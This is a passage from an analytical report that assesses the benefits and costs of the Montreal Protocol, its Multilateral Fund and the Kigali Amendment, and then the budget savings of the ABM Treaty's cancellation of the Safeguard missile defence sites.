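These figures count some documents more than once, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one of the 14 substitutes. Dugoua therefore also treated the substitutes as a single group, counted each document once, and compared the total with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of pollutants that matched the group's earlier trend. This method gave smaller increases of 135% for patents and 177% for articles, which are the safer figures to quote.

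| Estimate | Extra patents a year | Increase | Extra articles a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each substitute | 21 | almost 400% | 13 | over 500% |
| All 14 as one group | 84 | 135% | 49 | 177% |

The European Community suspected during the negotiations that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. If so, those companies should have rushed to patent the substitutes once the treaty was signed, before a competitor could. Dugoua found that patenting instead rose gradually, and that the treaty's effect on it became statistically significant only in 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

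She also considered whether companies were responding to worried customers. But six of the substitutes had only industrial uses that consumers would never see, such as cleaning precision parts, and patents rose sharply for almost all of them too.

This is good evidence that companies did not have the whole solution ready in 1987, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research. The comparison group controls for trends that affected all industrial chemicals, but not for events that affected only CFCs. In March 1988, just after the treaty, scientists established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That finding might have led to strict national laws even without a treaty, and companies would then have needed substitutes for industrial uses as well. The estimate also includes the effects of the treaty's 1990 and 1992 amendments and 1990 American legislation,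 and it measures research rather than tonnes of CFCs.

Dugoua's larger argument is that the treaty's first targets helped make stricter ones possible. The 1987 targets were modest enough that recycling and more careful use could provide many of the early cuts cheaply. But companies believed that the rules would bind them and their competitors, so they invested in research. That research made further cuts cheaper, which allowed governments to agree on a complete phase-out that had seemed too expensive in 1987. If she is right, the 1987 text deserves part of the credit for the later amendments.

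### Splitting the credit

The table uses EPA's figures up to 2100 to show how much the benefit credited to the treaty depends on what countries would have done alone. The first row repeats the split of avoided American skin cancers between the 1987 text and the amendments. The shares for unilateral action are invented. The calculation assumes that countries acting alone would have made the same cheap cuts that the 1987 text required, so it subtracts their share from the 1987 text's benefit first.

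| Invented share for unilateral action | Unilateral action | 1987 text | Amendments | Total due to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 65 million | 39 million | 104 million |
| 20% | 21 million | 44 million | 39 million | 83 million |
| 40% | 42 million | 23 million | 39 million | 62 million |
| 60% | 62 million | 3 million | 39 million | 42 million |

At 40%, the 1987 text would lose nearly two-thirds of its credit and the treaty as a whole would lose two-fifths. The costs due to the treaty would also fall. If countries acting alone would eventually have banned CFCs completely, their share would also reduce the credit for the amendments.

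Nobody seems to have measured the true share. Most of the cancers in this count come from severe ozone loss in the second half of the century. Under EPA's forecast, American action alone would have made less and less difference during that period. A low share is therefore more plausible than a high one, at least if the rest of the world had kept increasing its use of CFCs.

The table assumes that if governments had failed to agree in 1987, they would never have agreed. The talks could well have failed. As Dugoua recounts from the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, President Reagan unexpectedly overruled officials in his own administration to approve the agreement. The United Kingdom, the main European opponent, had also given up the presidency of the European Community by then. Had the talks collapsed, the scientific findings of 1988 would probably have brought governments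 back to negotiations within a few years. If so, the 1987 agreement prevented only the damage that a few years' delay would have caused, which would be far smaller than any total in the table.

### The return of CFC-11

An episode long after the phase-out offers some evidence of what would happen without enforcement. Once companies stopped making insulating foam with CFC-11, the only emissions should have been slowly declining leaks from old foam. But in 2018, scientists reported that measurements from remote monitoring stations pointed to thousands of tonnes of new emissions each year, starting after 2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by some of the scientists involved, describes how they used measurements from Korea and Japan to find the source.

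The Chinese government cracked down. It found 16 companies using CFC-11 illegally, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2021), a campaign group. It sent supervisors to all 16 producers of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and installed equipment there to track production in real time. It also announced six new testing laboratories and proposed higher fines. The treaty's members took up the matter within months, and their technical panel produced a task force report on the emissions (TEAP, 2019). By 2019 emissions were falling again.

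The episode weakens the argument that better substitutes would have ended CFC use by themselves. Foam makers had had alternatives for years, and some still went back to CFC-11 when they thought they could get away with it. Without a treaty, they would not have broken any international rule, and other governments would have had much less reason to press China to stop them.

However, scientists measuring the air caught the violation, not the treaty's own reporting system, and it took them about six years. They could trace the emissions partly because Korea and Japan had monitoring stations downwind, while most stations are in North America and Europe. The harm was also small compared with the treaty's benefits. EPA estimates that if the emissions had stopped in 2020, they would have caused extra American skin cancers equal to 0.03% of the number it credits the Protocol with preventing up to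 2100.

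## The unplanned climate benefit of the Montreal Protocol

CFCs warm the planet as well as destroying ozone. They absorb infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, causes about as much warming as 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂). Phasing out these gases therefore slowed global warming, although governments signed the Protocol to protect the ozone layer and its text set no climate goals.

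The treaty also helped the climate indirectly, by protecting plants. Plants take CO₂ out of the air and store the carbon in their tissues and in the soil. Strong ultraviolet radiation stunts their growth, so a much thinner ozone layer would have left more CO₂ in the air. Economists call a gain like this, outside the purpose of an agreement, a co-benefit.

### Emissions avoided by 2010

Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, compared actual emissions with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, Rowland and Molina never give their 1974 warning about CFCs, consumers keep buying CFC sprays, and production of the two main CFCs grows by 3% to 7% a year from 1975. Only the second scenario isolates the treaty's effect. It keeps the early aerosol cuts but removes the Protocol, and production of all ozone-depleting substances grows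 by 2% to 3% a year from 1987.

The researchers expressed each gas as the amount of CO₂ that would trap the same heat over 100 years, then subtracted two offsets. Ozone is a greenhouse gas, so losing it cools the surface slightly, and the treaty prevented some of this cooling. Companies also replaced some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but do trap heat.

| Effect of the Protocol in 2010 | Billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year |
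|---|---|
| Emissions of ozone-depleting substances avoided | 13.3 to 16.7 |
| Minus lost cooling from ozone depletion | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Minus emissions of HFCs | 0.9 |
| Net emissions avoided | 9.7 to 12.5 |

The net figure is about a third of the CO₂ that the researchers expected the world to emit in 2010. The deduction for HFCs is small because, by their estimate, companies phased out about 80% of the ozone-depleting substances without using other fluorocarbons. They switched to different chemicals and products, changed their manufacturing processes, or used less of the substances.

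The researchers compared this result with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its first targets required 40 countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5.8% from 1990 levels. Their emissions would otherwise have risen by about 6%, so meeting the targets meant avoiding roughly 2 billion tonnes a year. The Montreal Protocol avoided about five or six times as much.

This ratio depends on the assumed growth in CFC use, but the ozone treaty's reduction exceeds the Kyoto target even without any growth. Emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by about 8 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year between 1990 and 2010. Subtracting 30% for the two offsets leaves 5.6 billion tonnes, nearly three times the Kyoto target.

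The Montreal Protocol's share of the reduction is harder to establish. The scenario without it assumes no further national laws or public action. Velders and colleagues point out that governments would almost certainly have put most of these gases into the Kyoto Protocol if the Montreal Protocol had not existed. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, and cuts would probably have come later and cost more. But if Velders and colleagues are right, some of the emissions avoided after 2005 would have been avoided even without the Montreal Protocol.

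Advocates sometimes credit the treaty with what consumers and national governments did before it. IGSD writes that the success in reducing these gases will delay warming by "up to 45 years", but that figure comes from a scenario that assumes no 1974 warning and the highest growth rate. The estimate for the Protocol alone is 7 to 12 years, which is how long CO₂ would take to add as much heating as the treaty had prevented by 2010. IGSD gives both estimates in an endnote.

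### From emissions to temperature

Climate modellers have also simulated a world in which the two main CFCs grow by 3% a year from 1974. By 2050, the extra CFCs add about 1.4°C to global warming in their model. Ozone loss offsets about 0.3°C of this, and the absence of CFC substitutes offsets about 0.1°C, so the net benefit of avoiding that world is about 1°C. The benefit is largest in the Arctic, at 3°C to 4°C in most of the region. Because the simulation starts in 1974, these estimates include the effect of the early aerosol bans as well as the treaty.

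The 2022 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, the treaty's official scientific review, estimates that the treaty will avoid 0.5°C to 1°C of warming by mid-century. As IGSD quotes it, the review compares the real world with an "extreme scenario" in which use of ozone-depleting substances grows by 3% to 3.5% a year.

### Where the 2.5°C figure comes from

Advocates most often quote a larger figure, 2.5°C of warming avoided by 2100. It comes from the 2021 *Nature* study of plants and ultraviolet radiation mentioned earlier, led by Paul Young of Lancaster University. The University of Exeter's *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming, research shows* describes how the team linked models of the ozone layer, plant damage, the carbon cycle and the climate. In the scenario without the treaty, CFC use grows by about 3% a year.

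In this scenario, the ozone layer collapses worldwide by the 2040s. By 2050, sunlight in Europe and the United States carries more ultraviolet radiation than sunlight in the tropics does today. Plants grow less, and by 2100 vegetation and soils hold 580 billion tonnes less carbon. The air contains 165 to 215 parts per million more CO₂, an increase of 40% to 50%.

The total has two parts:

- About 1.7°C comes from the heat that the CFCs themselves would have trapped. UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* (2021), an announcement from a research centre that took part, attributes this part to previous research.
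- About 0.85°C, with a range of 0.65°C to 1.0°C, comes from the carbon that plants and soils would have failed to store. This was the study's new finding.

IGSD appears to have reported the study's tonnes of carbon as tonnes of CO₂. It gives the carbon saved as 325 to 690 billion tonnes of CO₂, or up to 17 years of emissions. But 580 billion tonnes of CO₂ could raise the gas's atmospheric concentration by only about 74 parts per million, far less than the study found. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO₂, so IGSD seems to have understated this benefit almost fourfold. The University of Exeter puts the 580 billion tonnes of carbon at 50 to 60 years of current emissions.

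The 2.5°C estimate is much less reliable than the range for mid-century. At 3% growth a year, CFC use in 2100 would be about 28 times its 1987 level. Anna Harper, who co-wrote the study, describes a "catastrophic collapse of forests and croplands" by mid-century, and it is hard to believe that governments would have let CFC use keep growing for 50 years after that. The carbon part is especially doubtful as a forecast of what would have happened because it depends on ozone losses far larger than any observed so far, as do the skin cancer estimates after 2065.

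### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs offset little of the protocol's climate benefit in 2010, but by 2016 their use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the UN office that administers the treaty. Demand for cooling was rising, and companies needed replacements for CFCs and for the transitional chemicals that had followed them. Without new limits, annual HFC emissions would have roughly tripled, from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

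In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to bring HFCs under the Protocol. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to reduce HFC production and consumption in steps from a baseline, on three timetables.

| Group | First limits | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| A second developing group, including India | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

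According to the briefing, the schedule would avoid more than 80 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent by 2050, preventing about 0.1°C of warming by then and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) puts the 2022 scientific assessment's range at 0.3°C to 0.5°C and says a new assessment is expected at the end of 2026. IGSD's 0.5°C figure comes from a 2013 paper, published three years before the amendment, on what replacing HFCs with available alternatives could achieve. Officials also cite 1°C, but that figure includes the effect of more efficient air conditioners and refrigerators, which the amendment's limits on HFCs do not require.

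Ratifications rose from 169 in November 2025 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/17*, 2025) to 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties a year later (allAfrica, *Rwanda*). The 22 that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

The early results are encouraging. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. But one year of decline is not much evidence that countries will keep to a schedule that runs to 2047, and the group of countries that includes India has not yet reached its first limit. Old equipment will also keep leaking HFCs for years after companies stop making the chemicals.

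Another problem is HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The emissions that countries report do not match what scientists infer from measurements of the air. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Poor coverage had already made the illegal CFC-11 emissions harder to trace, and without new stations it could do the same for other emissions.

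Adding Kigali's 0.5°C to the 2.5°C, for a total of 3°C, would overstate the regime's benefit. Nobody would have needed HFCs if CFC use had continued, so the original phase-out caused the HFC warming that Kigali reduces. Adding the two figures would be correct only if the 2.5°C already included a deduction for all the HFC warming expected without Kigali.

### What the avoided emissions are worth

Economists put a monetary value on emissions using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne of CO₂. IGSD quotes a central value of $185 per tonne, in 2020 dollars, from a 2022 paper by Rennert and colleagues, with a range of $44 to $413. The American government's value at the time was $51. The table applies these values to the net 9.7 to 12.5 billion tonnes that the Protocol avoided in 2010.

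| Social cost of carbon | Value of one year's avoided emissions |
|---|---|
| $44 | $430 billion to $550 billion |
| $51 | $490 billion to $640 billion |
| $185 | $1.8 trillion to $2.3 trillion |
| $413 | $4.0 trillion to $5.2 trillion |

These values are rough because the prices are for CO₂ emitted around 2020, and a tonne emitted earlier usually has a lower social cost. The conversion into CO₂-equivalent also ignores differences in when each gas does its damage. But the choice of price matters far more than either problem. IGSD claims that the Protocol saves society between $2 trillion and $9.5 trillion, and that range comes from pricing the same 51 billion tonnes at $40 or $185 a tonne.

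For comparison, EPA expects the Protocol to prevent 550,000 American skin cancer deaths by 2100. At the agency's value of $10.7 million per death avoided, this benefit is worth $5.9 trillion before discounting. Avoided emissions at the 2010 rate would be worth the same amount after about three years if valued at $185 a tonne, or after 9 to 12 years at $51.

The comparison understates the treaty's planned benefits, because it counts only American deaths avoided, while the social cost of carbon covers damage to the whole world. It also leaves out other planned benefits, such as fewer cataracts and less damage to crops. But discounting would greatly reduce the value of the avoided deaths, most of which lie decades ahead, and the $185 social cost of carbon is already discounted at 2%. The climate benefit may well be as large as the health benefit for which governments signed the treaty, but the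 figures are not comparable enough to show which is larger.

### How to count an unplanned gain

Suppose a treaty costs $10 billion and brings $8 billion in planned benefits, plus an unexpected $5 billion from a side effect. In retrospect, it produced a net gain of $3 billion. But a planner who knew only about the planned benefits would have expected a loss of $2 billion. She would have expected the same loss if she had thought the side effect equally likely to be a gain or a loss of $5 billion.

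An assessment of what the Montreal Protocol achieved should include the climate benefit, since people gained from it whatever the negotiators intended. An assessment of the 1987 decision itself should count only the benefits that a reasonable planner could have expected. Those included a small climate benefit, because the basic greenhouse effect of CFCs was known 12 years before the treaty. Velders and colleagues cite a 1975 paper in *Science* among the early work on it.

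But the planner could not have relied on a large net gain. She did not know which chemicals would replace CFCs or how strongly they would warm the planet. The cooling from ozone loss was also uncertain. As late as 2001, the UN's climate panel put it at about half the warming from ozone-depleting substances, with a wide margin of error. Later work lowered that estimate to about a fifth. There was no comparable estimate of the effect on plants and soils until 2021.

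An assessment of the treaty should also count its unplanned harms. The clearest is the warming from HFCs. HFC-23 emissions also count where the treaty increased production of HCFC-22. Campaigners also blame fluorinated refrigerants for pollution by PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that researchers have found PFAS in the Nairobi River, but this does not show how much came from refrigerants or how much would be there without the treaty.

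An analyst must also measure gains and harms against the same baseline, and cannot assume endless CFC use for the gains and an early switch to HFCs for the harms. If companies would have switched from CFCs to HFCs without a treaty, then the treaty is not responsible for the warming from HFCs, but it is also not responsible for avoiding much of the warming from CFCs.

Even with consistent rules for counting side effects, an assessment may favour a celebrated treaty, because researchers have more reason to look for its hidden benefits than for its hidden harms. No one estimated the Protocol's effect on plant carbon until 34 years after it was signed, and some of its unplanned harms may have gone unmeasured for just as long.

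## What the Multilateral Fund bought and at what price

Developed countries have paid for much of the phase-out in developing countries through the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol and the Green Economy* (2012) credits the Fund with helping persuade developing countries to join the treaty. The trade restrictions were the other inducement. UNEP carries out some of the Fund's projects, so it is not a neutral judge of the Fund.

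The treaty's members set the Fund's budget every three years, after their technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), estimate how much developing countries will need. An Executive Committee approves projects at two meetings a year. Its 14 members are split equally between developing and developed countries, so recipients help decide on grants. China and the United States both had seats in 2025.

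Four international bodies carry out most of the projects: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and UNEP. Donor governments can also run projects directly, but these account for about 5% of project money, according to the annual report of the Multilateral Fund (2025).

### How the Fund calculates a grant

The Fund pays only a project's incremental costs. For a manufacturer, these include new machinery, technical help, patents, safety measures for flammable gases and, for a limited time, higher running costs. A chemical producer can claim the profits it loses by closing a plant and the costs of compensating its workers and dismantling the site.

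The Committee also caps most grants to manufacturers at a fixed amount per kilogram, which it calls a cost-effectiveness threshold. It began discussing the rules for HFCs in 2017 and agreed on them in December 2024.

| Use of HFCs | Maximum grant per kg | Running costs allowed per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigeration | $13.76 | $5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | $16.50 | $5.50 |
| Home air conditioning | $13.60 | $7.60 |
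| Commercial air conditioning | $15.00 | $7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 |

Small companies can receive 32% more than these amounts in refrigeration and air conditioning, and 40% more in foam.

Suppose a company makes 500,000 refrigerators a year and puts 0.2 kg of an HFC in each, or 100,000 kg a year. The company wants to switch to isobutane, a flammable gas that has little effect on the climate. (This example applies the real rules to an invented company with invented costs.) Its government includes the factory in a national plan, and one of the agencies submits the plan to the Committee. To qualify for funding in most developing countries, the factory must date from before 2020. This rule stops anyone from building a factory just to claim money for converting it.

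New filling equipment, ventilation and gas detectors cost $1 million. Safer electrical parts add $1.50 to the cost of each refrigerator, but the new refrigerant is $0.50 cheaper, so running costs rise by $500,000 in the first year. This increase comes to $5.00 per kilogram, which is within the limit, but the total of $1.5 million comes to $15.00 per kilogram, which is over the limit. The Fund therefore pays $1,376,000, or $13.76 per kilogram, and the company pays the remaining $124,000. At the Fund's average rate of 11.7%, the agency's fee is about $162,000, which brings the Fund's total spending to about $15.40 per kilogram.

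### Contributions and budgets

According to the Multilateral Fund's web page *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025. The Fund had approved $4.49 billion of this for projects and paid out $3.90 billion.

The table gives the three latest budgets. The first two come from TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) and the third from the Ozone Secretariat.

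| Period | New contributions | Unspent money and interest | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $526 million | $439 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

Adding up the budgets overstates what donors gave, because unspent money is counted again in the next budget. By TEAP's figures, the budgets from 1991 to 2026 total $6.3 billion, but new contributions total $5.2 billion.

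Governments agreed to a 2027–2029 budget that covers 41% to 57% of the need estimated by TEAP, which was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*). Many delegates complained that the amount did not reflect what countries would need (EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026)), while the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. Donors had some reason for caution, since the Fund had $594 million in May 2025 that it had not yet allocated.

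### Average cost per kilogram

By mid-2025 the Fund had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. These had phased out 498,605 ODP tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, at an average cost of $8.59 per kilogram. ODP tonnes weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11.

The costs in the last column come from dividing the money approved, including agency fees, by the tonnes phased out so far.

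| Sector | Money approved | ODP tonnes phased out | Cost per ODP kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons (fire suppressants) | $91 million | 88,517 | $1.03 |
| Process agents (aids in making other chemicals) | $130 million | 71,735 | $1.82 |
| Aerosols | $93 million | 27,606 | $3.37 |
| Chemical production | $520 million | 100,269 | $5.19 |
| Foam | $445 million | 69,790 | $6.37 |
| Refrigeration | $613 million | 51,684 | $11.87 |
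| Solvents | $109 million | 7,320 | $14.86 |
| Fumigants | $136 million | 8,451 | $16.15 |
| Phase-out plans | $1,358 million | 70,386 | $19.29 |

Much of the variation comes from weighting each kilogram by how much ozone it destroys. Halons look cheap partly because each kilogram destroys so much ozone, while HCFCs, the transitional chemicals that followed CFCs, look expensive because each kilogram destroys little. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) gives developing countries' HCFC use as 218,555 actual tonnes or 12,857 ODP tonnes, a ratio of about 17 to 1. At that ratio, a grant of $5 per actual kilogram is $85 per ODP kilogram. These averages are therefore not comparable with the HFC thresholds, which use actual kilograms.

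The overall average also understates the cost of keeping a kilogram out of the air. It divides by the sum of 205,377 tonnes of production and 293,228 tonnes of consumption, which can count a tonne twice if one factory made it and another used it. Dividing by consumption alone raises the average to $14.61 a kilogram.

### Delays, fees and results

Agency fees range from about 8% of project money at UNEP to 14% at UNDP. They do not cover the Fund's own secretariat and meetings. An average of 11.7% seems moderate for thousands of projects, many of them small, in 144 countries.

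The Fund reports that its projects have phased out 2% more ozone-depleting substances than it expected from all approved projects, including those still under way. All of this surplus comes from halons, whose phase-out exceeded the plan by about 20,000 ODP tonnes. The other sectors together fell about 10,000 ODP tonnes short, at least partly because some projects are unfinished.

Progress on HFCs has been slow. By May 2025 companies had phased out only 895 of the 12,180 tonnes in approved projects, though many of the plans were very new. Governments often apply late for their next instalment. The agencies told the Committee that these delays would not cause any country to miss its targets, which suggests the targets leave some slack. Some projects go wrong. In 2025 the Committee told UNIDO to return the money left over from a project to convert a Jordanian air conditioner factory to propane,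 after an earlier suggestion that the company use the equipment for a different product.

The Fund's performance scores are weak evidence of its effect because they compare agencies with their own business plans. Every agency scored at least 80 out of 100 for 2023. After an outside assessment of its evaluation work, the Committee adopted an evaluation policy in May 2025 and asked for options for tracking whether anyone acts on evaluators' recommendations. It had reported on its response to a 2004 review, but had gone 34 years without a permanent tracking system.

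### Would companies have switched anyway?

The cost per kilogram covers all the chemicals companies phased out with the Fund's money, including any that they would have phased out anyway. UNEP's 2012 study found that new technologies often reduced costs and made products more reliable. If so, some companies would probably have adopted them without a grant. The Fund deducts savings when it calculates running costs, but this doesn't correct for companies that would have switched by themselves a few years later. But a company in a poor country may lack the capital or expertise to make a change, even one that would pay for itself.

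A recent example from Brazil fits both views. UNIDO says companies there are converting whole product lines beyond what the Fund paid for, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. The grants may have shown these companies that the technology worked, or the companies may have already been ready to switch, in which case the Fund paid for a change that was about to happen anyway.

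Choosing the cheapest projects can make this problem worse, because companies are most likely to make cheap changes without help. For example, if a project costs $4 per kilogram but 80% of the reduction would have happened anyway, each kilogram the Fund prevents costs $20. If a second project costs $12 per kilogram but only 20% of the reduction would have happened anyway, each kilogram prevented costs $15, so the second project is the better use of money.

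Payments to chemical producers raise the same issue. If a plant earns $2 million a year and would have run for another ten years, closing it costs the owner $20 million before discounting. If it would have closed after three years anyway, the loss is only $6 million, and a $20 million grant gives the owner a $14 million windfall. The owner therefore has an incentive to overstate how long the plant would have run.

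Defenders of such payments can reply that governments might not have agreed to close the plants without them, and that closing a plant makes it harder for its customers to go back to the old chemical. The windfall is also a transfer from donors to owners, so the world as a whole does not lose $14 million. But the Fund could have spent that money on other reductions.

The Fund also pays some companies twice. It helped manufacturers replace HCFCs with HFCs, and its new rules let many of them claim again for replacing the HFCs. Companies that switched to HFCs at their own expense before 2025 can also claim. Refusing these claims would have punished companies for acting early and encouraged others to wait for a grant, so the payments are less wasteful than they look.

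### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, traps about 14,000 times as much heat as the same mass of CO₂. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it and sell them to buyers in rich countries. Critics objected that this gave factories a reason to produce more HFC-23.

Suppose a factory produces 3 kg of HFC-23 with every 100 kg of HCFC-22, and a credit for one tonne of CO₂ sells for $10. Destroying the 3 kg earns credits for 42 tonnes, worth $420, or $4.20 for each kilogram of HCFC-22. If HCFC-22 sells for $2 per kilogram, the credits are worth more than twice as much as the product. The factory could profit from making HCFC-22 that nobody needs, or from running its process badly to produce more HFC-23.

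These credits, which the Multilateral Fund did not issue, worked against its efforts to reduce HCFC-22. The Fund's own grants avoid most of the problem because they cover the cost of reducing HFC-23 emissions, which is far below what the credits could earn. The Kigali Amendment also made it mandatory to control these emissions. A company may still delay until someone offers to pay, and because some of the HFC-23 in the atmosphere is unexplained, it is unclear whether factories are destroying as much as they report.

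### Illegal trade

If smugglers replace the chemicals that a project eliminated, the Fund has paid for a reduction that did not last. The illegal use of CFC-11 in China showed that a completed phase-out can partly reverse. If a tenth of all the tonnes eliminated came back this way, the Fund's average cost would rise from $8.59 to $9.54 per kilogram.

Nobody knows the true share. The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates that between 2014 and 2024 developing countries produced 19,976 ODP tonnes more HCFCs than they consumed, enough for 1.7 years of use at the current limit. That surplus could supply a black market, but companies may also have stored it or exported it legally, and some of the data may be wrong.

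The Fund pays to train customs officers. In July 2026, its Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to monitor the air for banned chemicals (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). EcoPortal reports that possible host countries worry about legal liability and control of their data. At the November 2026 meeting, governments disagreed about whether the Ozone Secretariat's reports on illegal trade should cover online marketplaces.

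### Cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit

The Fund says it has avoided greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of $0.07 per tonne of CO₂-equivalent. IGSD (2023) compares this with the UN climate panel's benchmark of $20 per tonne for lower-cost options. This comparison is about cost-effectiveness, or how much it costs to avoid a tonne one way rather than another. It does not show whether avoiding the tonne was worth the cost, which a cost-benefit analysis would assess.

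The $0.07 per tonne figure is $3.6 billion in grants divided by the 51 billion tonnes of emissions that developing countries avoided. This calculation excludes companies' own spending and attributes every avoided tonne to the Fund. The Fund's web page also gives a figure of 2.2 billion tonnes for roughly the same period, which would raise the cost to $1.64 per tonne. The 2.2 billion figure probably counts the fall in annual use once, while the 51 billion figure adds up the emissions avoided each year.

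The next table shows how the Fund's average costs change if it caused only part of the reductions. The shares are invented.

| Share that the Fund caused | Cost per ODP kg | Cost per tonne of CO₂-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.59 | $0.07 |
| 50% | $17 | $0.14 |
| 10% | $86 | $0.71 |
| 1% | $859 | $7.06 |

Because the cost per tonne was low, the Fund could have been a bargain even if it caused only a small share of the reduction. The low cost is not evidence that the Fund caused the reduction. UNEP's study reports that the cancers and cataracts avoided are worth more than 11 times the direct investment in the phase-out, but that ratio covers the whole Protocol, so it cannot show what the grants achieved.

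The refrigerator factory is a better test. On average, a kilogram of the HFCs in the Fund's approved projects warms the planet about 1,900 times as much as a kilogram of CO₂, so it does about $96 of damage at the US government's earlier value of $51 per tonne of CO₂. The conversion costs about $16.60 per kilogram of annual use, including the company's share. If all the gas would eventually have leaked, the avoided damage covers that cost once the grant brings the switch forward by about two months.

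## Budget savings from SALT and the ABM Treaty

Savings from arms control are measured in dollars, so analysts do not have to put a price on a life or a tonne of carbon dioxide. They still have to guess what the government would have bought without the treaty, and military plans are a poor guide because legislatures often refuse to pay for them. American missile defence is the clearest case because the ABM Treaty stopped work on a site the Army was already building.

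### The cancelled Safeguard sites

President Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defence system in March 1969. The full plan had 12 sites, with about 900 nuclear-armed interceptor missiles and 19 radars. Four sites would protect fields of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based nuclear force, from a Soviet attack. The other eight would mainly protect the population from an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack.

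The ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, limited each country to two sites, with 100 interceptors per site. That day, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird told the Army to stop work everywhere except at Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to a U.S. Army history. A newspaper near the Malmstrom site in Montana reported that thousands of workers had lost their jobs.

Safeguard cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars, according to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010). The Army declared the Grand Forks site fully operational in September 1975. Within days, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down, and it left service in February 1976.

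Much of the $30 billion presumably went on development that all 12 sites would have shared, so each of the other 11 would have cost far less. Multiplying $30 billion by 11 would therefore overstate what the treaty saved on them. It is also very uncertain how many sites the United States would have built. The table shows how far each site had got by February 1972, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 73 Safeguard Rationale* (1972).

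| Site | Progress | What Congress had allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Forks | About 80% built | Construction |
| Malmstrom | 5% to 10% built | Construction |
| Whiteman | Some equipment on order | Preparation only, after withdrawing approval to build |
| Warren | Not started | Preparation only |
| Washington, D.C. | Not started | Nothing |
| Seven others | Not started | Nothing |

Suppose that without the treaty Malmstrom had an 80% chance of completion, Whiteman and Warren 40% each, and the other eight sites 5% each. These chances are invented, but they fit the order in the table. The expected number of extra sites is then two (0.8 + 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.05). If all sites cost the same, the treaty saved about 18% of the cost of the 11 extra sites in the official plan.

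### Would Safeguard have ended without a treaty?

Safeguard faced political opposition from the start. Its predecessor, Sentinel, would have put nuclear-armed interceptors near ten major cities. Residents objected, and critics called the bases "megaton magnets" because they would attract Soviet missiles. Nixon moved the sites away from cities, but in August 1969 the Senate still split 50 to 50 on whether to stop Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie in its favor. Supporters won later votes more easily, though Congress kept reducing the number of sites.

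The system also had serious technical weaknesses. Each site depended on one large radar to guide its interceptors, so destroying that radar would disable the whole site. Decoys could confuse the system at high altitude, and enough warheads could overwhelm it. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes near-unanimous agreement that Safeguard could not protect the population from a heavy Soviet attack.

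Even the organisations building the system doubted its value. Spinardi's archival research shows that in one Army analysis, the first two sites would have saved only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House in 1970 that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to defence.

Nixon thought the United States gave up almost nothing in the treaty. In a taped White House meeting in June 1972, he said there "wouldn't be a prayer" of getting another missile defence site through Congress without the agreement (*Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, published by the State Department). He was preparing to defend the treaty against critics who thought it conceded too much, so he had some reason to play down what it gave up. But he was speaking privately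 to advisers who knew Congress well, and the voting record supports him.

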